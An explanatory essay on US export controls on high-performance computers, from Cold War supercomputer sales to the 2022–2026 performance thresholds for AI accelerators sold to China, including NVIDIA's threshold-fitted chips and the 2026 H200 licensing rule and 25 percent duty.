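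That second sale had collapsed before they spoke. Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American agencies argued for two years over how to stop India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer because the computer used 11-year-old technology, so it took the machine apart to test replacement parts.

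India had meanwhile spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available computers. By 1993 the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, according to Auerbach, though still far behind Cray's best. That figure probably refers to peak speed, which many programs can't reach on a machine with so many separate processors. The Param cost about $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes.

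Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade policy for Cray, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if India had to build its own machine, the policy had made it work for what it wanted, and that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Both may be right, since India lost a few years and Cray lost a customer and gained a rival. The public record of the sale does not show whether those years mattered to India's weapons programme, which is the important question.

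### The arrangement with Japan

The United States could insist on safeguards in India only if other suppliers did the same, and in the mid-1980s the supplier that mattered was Japan. The two governments had cooperated since 1984 to keep supercomputers from countries that were trying to build nuclear weapons, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*. When India showed interest in a Japanese machine, Washington and Tokyo agreed in November 1986 on rules for competing for the sale. Washington soon complained that Japan had broken them.

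They concluded a fuller arrangement in June 1991 (White House, 1991). It defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of theoretical peak performance, like TPP. Sales to countries that posed a security or proliferation risk required strict safeguards, and each government would consult the other before every such sale. Exports to most friendly countries would become simpler. The two governments also hoped to bring in European countries whose companies were starting to make supercomputers.

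The arrangement needed only two governments to agree, while CoCom had 17 members by then, and it covered the few countries that could make the product. It did not end commercial rivalry. By 1995 the United States wanted looser limits, and the State Department had proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted them, according to Milhollin's Wisconsin Project, which urged Japan to refuse.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

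The worst known breach of the allies' export controls involved machine tools. From 1982, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, delivered large milling machines to a Soviet shipyard, and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied their computer controls. The machines could carve ship propellers with complicated shapes. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the companies described the equipment in their export paperwork as a simpler, permitted kind.

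The sales became public in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter and therefore harder to find. Critics replied that Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, so it is hard to say how much the machines helped.

CoCom had no power to punish either company. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and raised its penalties for illegal exports, and Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. The threat of losing the American market restored discipline. In 1951 the threat of losing American aid had served the same purpose, but by the 1980s the United States no longer gave its richer allies enough aid for that threat to work.

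### The Bucy report and the Academy study

Two official reviews examined what the controls should cover and what they cost. The first, in 1976, came from a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. It concluded that the United States should worry less about finished products and more about the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. A country that buys a computer factory, with training for its staff, can go on making computers and improving them. Congress adopted the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies.

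The second review was a 1987 study by a National Academies panel. Its best-known numbers, a loss of $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, come from an appendix by the economist Finan, *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*.

Finan based his estimates on a natural experiment in one small industry. In April 1984 the US government lifted licence requirements on about half the categories of analytic instruments, and eight months later it restored many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, the researchers found that exports were about 7 percent higher than they would otherwise have been after the requirements were lifted, and 12 percent lower after many were restored. Finan assumed that licensing cost American firms 10 percent of their sales in allied countries, and used his judgment to adjust that rate for other destinations.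 He assumed half that rate for exports under bulk licences, which covered many shipments at once, and a tenth of it for goods from the same industries that needed no individual permission.

| Part of the estimate | 1985 loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Paperwork and compliance | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
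| Licences denied | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

The job figure comes from multiplying the $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion. Finan used standard multipliers to estimate the total loss of national output at $17.1 billion.

These figures are much less reliable than they look. They apply a result for analytic instruments to $62 billion of licensed trade. The total also counts some money twice, because the lost sales would have paid for part of the lost research and supplied part of the lost profits. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* warns that lost sales are a poor measure of economic cost because other gains and losses offset them. Finan, however, considered the total conservative because he left out long-term effects such as customers losing trust in American suppliers.

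Finan compared the controls with a world in which every CoCom country applied the same rules, rather than with free trade. His $9.3 billion estimate is therefore mostly the cost of being stricter and slower than one's allies. Refused licences account for only $0.5 billion. The largest part came from customers in friendly countries who bought elsewhere to avoid American paperwork.

*An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a report by a National Academies panel, argues that export controls had a compelling justification but covered far too much. A third of license applications for sales outside the communist world were for items so ordinary that American officials rarely refused them even to the Soviet bloc. One customs officer abroad told the panel that his team spent most of its time "chasing after PCs".

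Evidence on the benefits of the controls was thinner. Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence showed that 70 percent of the Western items Soviet collectors acquired were under some form of export control, but that the collectors met only about a third of their requirements each year. American intelligence believed they were paying at least twice the market price. The panel concluded that controls slowed Soviet acquisition and made it more expensive but rarely stopped it. A Pentagon study had estimated that approving a sample of rejected applications would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The panel gave that figure little weight because the Pentagon did not share its supporting data and had not checked whether the Soviet Union could get the items elsewhere.

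### Foreign availability and the limits of the 1990s

Foreign availability means that a buyer who is refused a product can get a comparable one from another country. If a French company will sell TASS an equivalent computer, Sperry would lose the sale after an American refusal, but the Soviet Union would be little affected. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required American officials to consider foreign availability and, with some exceptions, to drop a control if foreign products of similar quality were available in large enough quantities to make it ineffective.

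It was difficult to decide which foreign computers were comparable to American ones. Earlier that year the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that nobody appeared to be responsible for setting a standard. A foreign machine might match an American one on paper but lack software or spare parts. Availability also depends partly on diplomacy. India could buy Japanese supercomputers in 1986 only as long as Japan was willing to sell them, and the arrangement between Japan and the United States existed to settle whether it would.

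Licensing became harder to manage in the 1990s because ordinary computers were getting faster so quickly. In 1990 Control Data received a licence to sell the Soviet Union six mainframes, for analysing the safety of nuclear reactors, for $32 million. They were the most powerful computers any Western country had sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990). After the Soviet Union collapsed, the main worry was that countries such as India, Pakistan and Iraq would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons.

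President Clinton announced new limits on computer exports in October 1995, effective January 1996. GAO (1998) describes how they divided countries into four tiers. Close allies in the first tier could buy computers of any speed without a licence, while countries in the fourth, which the United States accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military buyers in that tier needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one for any above 7,000. The civilian threshold was about 36 times the one in the 1991 arrangement with Japan. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 also sorted countries into tiers.

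A higher limit could allow a sale that officials had already rejected, as an Israeli purchase illustrates. In October 1995, officials from five agencies voted down the sale of a 2,625-MTOPS Cray to the Israeli Ministry of Defense because it was going to a secret military site. They later approved the same computer for the same site, after the government had stopped treating machines below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

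Manufacturers complained that each new threshold soon covered ordinary business machines, while opponents of nuclear proliferation thought the government was raising the thresholds to please the industry. Congress partly sided with these opponents in a law for the 1998 fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the law's requirements included export notifications and checks after delivery. But the thresholds kept rising, and by 2002 the limit for third-tier countries was 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure. Limits on single computers also could not stop a buyer from linking smaller machines together, as India had done with the Param.

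### What carries over to accelerators

The biggest difference is that Cold War buyers could turn to French, Japanese and eventually Indian computer makers, while today's buyers have far fewer alternatives to NVIDIA and its Taiwanese manufacturer. An American refusal therefore has more effect now than it did on TASS, at least until Chinese firms can supply comparable chips in volume. The Param suggests that this may not last long. India built it in about three years for $10 million, though it used processors that anyone could buy, and making an advanced accelerator is much harder. That difficulty also limits the comparison with the Nene. Soviet factories could copy the British engine within about two years, but a Chinese engineer with an H200 still lacks the factory that made it, so Bucy's distinction between products and the means of making them fits accelerators well.

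China also depends on American chips more than the Soviet Union ever depended on American computers. Moscow was short of hard currency and spent about $10 billion on its own computer industry between 1970 and 1975, according to Time's report on the Cyber 76. The exceptions CoCom approved in 1977, across all products, totaled $214 million, or a little over $1 billion in today's prices. NVIDIA sold China more than twice that in licensed Hopper chips in one quarter of 2026. A bigger trade gives the United States more influence over the buyer, but it also makes refusing licenses more expensive for American companies, which gives them more reason to lobby against refusal.

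India's second Cray became obsolete and unsaleable during a two-year licensing dispute. At the rate NVIDIA's chips have been improving, a new chip is about 2.6 times as fast as one from two years earlier, so a slow review can have the same effect as a refusal. Fixed performance limits also become outdated, as they did in the 1990s.

The old safeguards do not scale easily. Guards could watch a Cray because it was one machine in one room. Monthly visits are much harder to arrange for hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres whose customers may be in other countries. American officials faced an early version of the remote-access problem in the 1980s, when a working group on supercomputer security drew up voluntary guidelines. The National Science Foundation accepted all of them except the measures for remote terminals, according to a declassified CIA record.

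CoCom's unanimity rule has no equivalent for accelerators. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over each other's sales. The United States now relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control chips made in Taiwan without a vote. This avoids the delays of CoCom's reviews in Paris, but it resembles the re-export licences that French and German officials resented in the 1970s. It also works only as long as the countries where the chips are made cooperate.

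None of the computer licences in these Cold War records imposed a charge on the sale, although the government did charge for some arms exports. Governments asked for signed promises, access to the machine, guards, smaller models and sometimes diplomatic favours. Shukla recalled hearing that India had to buy its "very ordinary" Cray at full price to secure other technology agreements, but that money went to the manufacturer. A few people considered selling on better terms. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology*, a 1985 note, pointed out that computer technology now spread through repeated copying of updated versions, which created new possibilities for both selling it to the Soviet Union and controlling it.

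## The October 2022 controls and the attempt to draw a line by performance

The United States began restricting exports of AI accelerators by performance in 2022. In late August the government privately told NVIDIA and AMD to limit some of their exports, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Fortune (2023) put the NVIDIA sales at stake at $400 million a quarter. On 7 October the government released a public rule with numerical limits. Over the next three years NVIDIA designed chips to fall just below the limits, and officials kept revising the limits.

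### A larger lead

Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of aim (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He described the earlier approach as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also argued that export controls could weaken an adversary's forces over time, citing restrictions that he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

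Officials kept raising the computer limits of the 1990s, so those limits worked roughly as a sliding scale. A fixed limit falls further behind the best chips as they improve. BIS chose a computing-power threshold of 4,800 in 2022 and still used it in early 2025. NVIDIA's best chip reached 3.3 times that threshold in 2022 and 11.7 times in 2025.

Sullivan did not explain how officials should weigh a larger lead against lost trade. Under the old approach, they could at least tell when a control was stricter than necessary.

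### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List. A chip fell under the entry only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding up both directions and leaving out its links to ordinary memory.
- Its computing power came to 4,800 or more, on the measure that BIS later refined and named TPP.

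A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of exactly 4,800. The thresholds closely match NVIDIA's A100, its leading accelerator of 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. The entry also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600, so a seller could not escape the control by slowing a chip with software that the buyer could undo.

Exports of these chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS expected the new chip entries to add about 1,600 licence applications a year, compared with about 100 from the softer policy of January 2026.

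Refusing to sell chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent ones, so the rule also restricted the means of making them, as the Bucy report had recommended in 1976. BIS added advanced chipmaking tools to the control list. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knew that a Chinese factory would use it to make advanced chips. BIS again usually applied a presumption of denial, but it reviewed many applications case by case if the factory belonged to a company from the United States or a friendly country.

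The controls applied to people as well as goods. A "US person", which includes American citizens and companies, needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even with foreign equipment that had no American content. Help included shipping the equipment, arranging for someone else to ship it and servicing it. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that employed American engineers in China therefore had to keep them away from this work or apply for a licence.

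A separate provision on supercomputers required a licence for chips and other specified items if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese system capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. Rules that judged each chip alone could not stop a buyer from building such a system out of many weak chips, and this provision partly fixed that.

BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the controls, arguing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up battlefield decisions, and monitor its citizens. Its most specific evidence concerned the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build two supercomputers that US officials believed were being used for nuclear weapons work. But the university had been on the Entity List since 2015, and its case does not show that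 a commercial buyer such as an internet company would pass chips to the army. To justify covering the whole country, BIS argued that China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, which makes it hard for an exporter to know what a chip will be used for.

The United States imposed the controls alone. BIS promised to replace them with multilateral controls if an international export control group adopted the same limits. It used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in Taiwan, and it issued the controls without first seeking public comment.

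### The A800 and H800

About a month after the rule, NVIDIA confirmed that it was already making a replacement for the A100. The new chip, the A800, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022). An NVIDIA spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. At least two big Chinese server makers were offering the chip, one of them in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

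A simple example shows why slowing the links was worthwhile for NVIDIA. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds on A100s, of which 90 are spent on arithmetic and 10 waiting for data from other chips. On A800s the arithmetic still takes 90 milliseconds, but the waiting takes one and a half times as long, or 15 milliseconds, so the step takes 105. If the A100 is worth $30,000 to the buyer, the A800 is worth about $28,600. NVIDIA gives up about $1,400 a chip and keeps a sale it would otherwise almost certainly lose.

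NVIDIA has no reason to cut the bandwidth much further. At 200 gigabytes a second, each step would take 120 milliseconds and the chip would be worth $25,000, with no legal advantage over the A800. The most profitable chip is therefore one just under the limit. NVIDIA left itself some margin, since 550 gigabytes a second would also have been lawful. The slowdown depends on the work. A model that spends 40 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond step waiting would take 20 percent longer on A800s, but even that customer would much rather have an A800 than nothing.

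NVIDIA then made the H800, a version of its newer H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that both export models used chips basically identical to the originals. The H800 had slower links and much less 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI models hardly use. Its 16-bit speed was the same as the H100's, so its TPP was 15,832, more than three times the supposed limit.

That was possible because a chip needed a licence under 3A090 only if it met both conditions. As long as its links stayed below 600, the rule did not limit the speed of its arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 2022 limits would have left China with chips that had 1/3.54 of the TPP of NVIDIA's best chip in 2025. The same gap remained after the United States agreed to allow sales of the H200, because the H200 and the H800 have the same TPP.

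### The revision of October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as those inside them. It dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a chip under control. This ended lawful sales of the A800 and H800 without a licence.

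BIS expected companies to respond by selling larger numbers of smaller chips, so it added a test of performance density, or TPP per square millimetre. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If NVIDIA cut that design into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but the same density. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so both halves would need a licence.

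The revised entry had two bands:

| Band | TPP and performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which decides within 25 days whether to require a licence |
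| Neither | Anything lower | No licence under 3A090 |

Under the lower band, a seller could no longer design a chip just below the old limit of 4,800 and ship it without notifying officials, who would have 25 days to examine the sale. But the band also had a lower limit, and chips below it could still be shipped without notice.

BIS received 43 public submissions on the 2022 rule. Some called it too complicated for all but a few specialists, and a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and wanted the controls to be as narrow as its security aims allowed. The revision nonetheless widened them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing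 Equipment* (2023), a press release, lists a new worldwide licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, so that foreign factories would need permission to make chips for them.

### The H20

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the lower band. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent under the 2,400 at which the first part of the band begins. The second part begins at a TPP of 1,600 but also requires a density of at least 3.2. The H20 uses the H100's design, which has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. NVIDIA lowered both TPP and density by disabling much of the chip, because disabled circuits add no performance but still count towards the area.

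The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100, at 4.0 trillion bytes a second compared with 3.35 trillion. With the 70-gigabyte model from the first section of this subject, an H100 could generate at most 47 fragments of text a second for a single user, and an H20 at most 57. China could therefore buy a chip that was much worse than the H100 for training but better for some kinds of text generation. That advantage became more important from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

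### Memory chips and the letter of April 2025

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor. The new limit was 2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per square millimetre of the stack. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that, in practice, HBM2, a standard then about eight years old, generally remained exportable, while HBM2e and everything newer did not.

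The rule covered memory that a buyer would attach to its own processor, but not memory already packaged with a processor, which came under the limits for accelerators. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could no longer lawfully import the best memory for its own products, but a Chinese internet company could still buy the same kind of memory inside an H20. The policy made sense if the aim was to hold back Chinese chipmakers, though it did much less to limit the computing power of their potential customers.

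The Trump administration cut off exports of the H20 in April 2025 without changing the published thresholds. BIS can write to an individual company to say that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that its products will be put to a prohibited use, such as in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA received such a letter on 9 April. It told investors that officials had cited the supercomputer risk, and that the requirement applied to the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

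A letter like this removes the advantage of designing to a public limit, because officials can restrict the new product as soon as they see it. It also makes investment riskier. NVIDIA had built up stock and ordered parts for a chip that had been lawful to sell for more than a year. It first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, then recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It also reported $2.5 billion of H20 orders that it could not ship that quarter.

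The $4.5 billion was due more to the lack of warning than to the control itself. With six months' notice, NVIDIA could have stopped making H20s, but Chinese companies could also have bought as many as possible before the deadline. When companies complained in 2023 that the first rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS had similarly replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking tools. Later in 2025, the administration let H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

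### Effects on China's computing power

Under the October 2023 thresholds, the best single chip that China could lawfully buy had 1/23.6 of the TPP of NVIDIA's B300, or about 1/15 at 16 bits. These ratios assume that no controlled chips reached China and that it had nothing comparable of its own.

A rich buyer can make up for weak chips by buying more of them, so price matters at least as much as performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a dollar spent on the B300 bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on the H20. But their estimates also imply that a B300 cost about 4.6 times as much as an H20 for only twice the memory bandwidth, so the H20 offered more than twice as much bandwidth per dollar. By these measures, the controls made training much more expensive in China and did little to raise the cost of running finished models.

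The ratios don't account for how many chips China had. Estimates of its total computing power depend heavily on whether they are based on TPP or memory bandwidth, and on uncertain counts of imports.

Chinese companies also bought heavily. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. They were partly motivated by fear of tighter controls, but technology companies everywhere had been buying as many accelerators as they could get since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it is unclear how much of the buying was stockpiling. Not all of the chips arrived, because the October 2023 revision came before the deliveries planned for 2024.

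### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek became the most widely cited case in arguments about the controls. Its technical report on V3, a model it released in December 2024, describes a training run on 2,048 H800s that took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. V3 was competitive with leading American models, which many commentators took as proof that the controls had failed.

DeepSeek's training run is better evidence about the 2022 limits than about denying chips altogether. Those limits allowed the H800, which had the full 16-bit speed of an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster had as much raw computing speed for AI as 2,048 of the restricted chips. The H800's main handicap was slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around this partly by assigning 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, to communication, which the company wrote limited the speed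 of computation. Some of those units would probably have gone to communication on an H100 as well. The 2.8 million GPU-hours reported for the run also exclude earlier research and failed experiments, so they do not show how much computing power DeepSeek needed in total.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought the controls did matter. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, so the remark is fairly strong evidence that the controls constrained the company. However, an executive who wants his government's help in getting chips has some reason to emphasise the shortage, and the remark doesn't show how much better DeepSeek's models would have been without the controls.

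### Huawei's output

Huawei's Ascend 910C was China's best domestic accelerator in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the H200 only marginally more powerful, so the larger gap was in quantity. They cite an estimate that Chinese firms like Huawei had 5.3 percent of NVIDIA's production capacity in 2025 and would have 2.2 percent in 2027. That share could fall even if Chinese output grew, since NVIDIA was expanding quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He was defending his agency's controls, and outside analysts had higher estimates.

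These figures cannot show whether denial helped or hurt Huawei, because different controls had opposite effects. Refusing to sell NVIDIA's chips gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have ignored it, while refusing to sell manufacturing tools and memory made it harder for Huawei to serve them. If output was low at the end of 2025, the controls on tools and memory were probably more responsible than the controls on accelerators. Huawei could also still use memory it had bought before December 2024, so the full effect of the memory restriction had yet to appear.

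Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the controls can have a lasting effect. They compare them with Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the United States and continental Europe from building their own industries. But that comparison is about the long run, and a government may want only a delay of a few years if it expects those years to be decisive.

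### NVIDIA's sales in China

NVIDIA's annual accounts show that the controls did not stop its trade with China before 2025. The figures below include Hong Kong.

| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Share of total revenue (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.1 | 26 |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 21 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 17 |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 13 |

NVIDIA's revenue from China nearly tripled in the two years after the first full set of controls, but China's share of the company's total fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. Chips made to fit under the limits accounted for much of the growth in China. The company's accounts are a rough guide to where accelerators went, because they include gaming cards and record the customer's billing address, which may not be where the chips end up. They also cannot show what NVIDIA would have sold in China without the controls, which is needed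 to calculate what denial cost the company.

NVIDIA's H20 sales fell sharply after the April 2025 letter, from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month, before the license requirement took effect, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. By then the US government was willing to license the chip again, but the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it, so American policy was no longer the only obstacle to sales.

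## How the 25 percent charge on chips for China works

The United States first asked for a share of AI chip sales to China in August 2025, when it sought 15 percent of the revenue from the H20. In December President Trump announced a 25 percent payment on the much more powerful H200. Two legal acts put this into effect in January 2026. A BIS rule made H200 licences easier to get but required sellers to bring the chips into the United States for testing, and a presidential proclamation imposed a 25 percent duty on the chips when they arrived.

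### The 15 percent arrangement

In late July 2025, about three months after cutting off the H20, the US government began reviewing licence applications for it again. In August the administration announced that NVIDIA and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 percent of the proceeds (Fortune, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China (Fortune, 2025). By 27 August a few Chinese customers had licences, but NVIDIA had shipped nothing under them, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

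The government never published a regulation requiring the payment. NVIDIA described it as an "expectation" that officials had expressed. In a statement quoted by Capital Brief (2025), the company warned that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

Little money was at stake. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts H20 revenue under the new licences at about $60 million and the expected share at "15% or more". Fifteen percent of that revenue is $9 million, while NVIDIA had lost $4.5 billion on unsold H20s and cancelled orders after the April restriction. These sales are poor evidence of how buyers respond to a charge, because the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip at any price.

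### The December announcement

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that the United States would let NVIDIA ship the H200 to approved customers in China. He added that 25 percent would be "paid to" the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The percentage was higher than the one for the H20 in August, and the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

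Covington described the plan as a revenue-sharing agreement. A true revenue share would have needed a contract with each seller or a regulation, and the government never issued such a regulation for the H20. The administration chose an import duty instead, so customs officers could collect the money under an existing trade law. Whether the government may charge for permission to export at all is a separate legal question.

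### The licensing rule

BIS released its rule on 13 January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Neither the press release nor the rule mentions a payment.

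To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, while NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both. The seller must also provide certificates or promise to provide them before export. Without the certificates or that promise, officials review the application under a presumption of denial.

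The seller must show that exports to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times. This requirement covers all of the seller's advanced chips, including models it is not exporting. Suppose American cloud companies normally wait six months for Blackwell chips. If making H200s for China lengthened the wait to eight, NVIDIA could not honestly sign the certificate. The seller must also certify that the exports will not take factory capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

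This condition is hard to check, because officials would have to work out what a factory would have made otherwise. Their judgment would also depend on what they consider a normal lead time. NVIDIA (2026) reported "certain supply constraints" in its accounts for the quarter ending in July 2026, when it already held H200 licences.

A seller's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the product's launch. If NVIDIA has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers, it may export at most 500,000 to China and Macau. Adding up the chips' total processing performance (TPP) instead of counting chips gives the same limit here, because the chips are identical.

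NVIDIA's cumulative exports to China are capped at half the number of chips it has shipped for use in the United States. If it had shipped a million chips to American users and already exported 300,000 to China, it could export another 200,000. Chips that an American company buys for a data centre in Malaysia do not count towards the million, because they are not used in the United States. The H200 allowance will stop growing once American customers move on to newer models.

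The cap also makes it much less attractive to design special chips for China, as NVIDIA did with the A800, H800 and H20. The allowance for each chip is half of its U.S. sales, so a company can't sell China a chip it has never sold in the United States. Fortune reported that NVIDIA sold some surplus H20s outside China in mid-2025, but only those for use in the United States would count toward the allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security also describes the policy as covering chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and sellers must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch.

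**Customers.** The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them. It must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and submit the list of remote users and the account of physical security mentioned earlier.

Buyers that rent out computing power face a further condition: they need BIS's permission to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Read literally, the condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from training a model on licensed H200s and then publishing the weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. But BIS would have difficulty proving which chips the company had used.

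An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, but it can test a sample of its own choosing rather than every chip. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time, and sellers that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

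Testing makes it harder to pass off a faster chip as an H200, but a laboratory in Taiwan could make the same measurements without sending the chips across the Pacific twice. American officials can more easily supervise a laboratory in the United States, but the location also determines whether the seller owes the import duty.

BIS has promised to check the certificates routinely. According to Mayer Brown, both houses of Congress had passed a spending package by mid-January with at least $10 million for enforcing the restrictions on who may use these chips and for what. That is small compared with the trade the rule could allow. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 500,000 H200s would cost $15 billion.

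### Proclamation 11002

Trump signed the proclamation on 14 January, and both measures took effect the next day. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had been investigating semiconductor imports since April 2025. On 22 December, two weeks after the H200 announcement, the Commerce Secretary reported to the president that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

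The proclamation's stated purpose is to reduce this dependence and encourage manufacturing at home. It does not mention China, but the duty applies only to products in two narrow performance bands, each closely fitting one of the two chips named in the BIS rule.

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | NVIDIA H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
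| Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,918 and 6,000) |

White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) concludes from the bands and the exemptions that the duty is meant for chips that enter the United States on their way to China. This is much more convincing than the official explanation, because a duty on two models, with exemptions for most American users, gives companies little reason to build factories in the United States.

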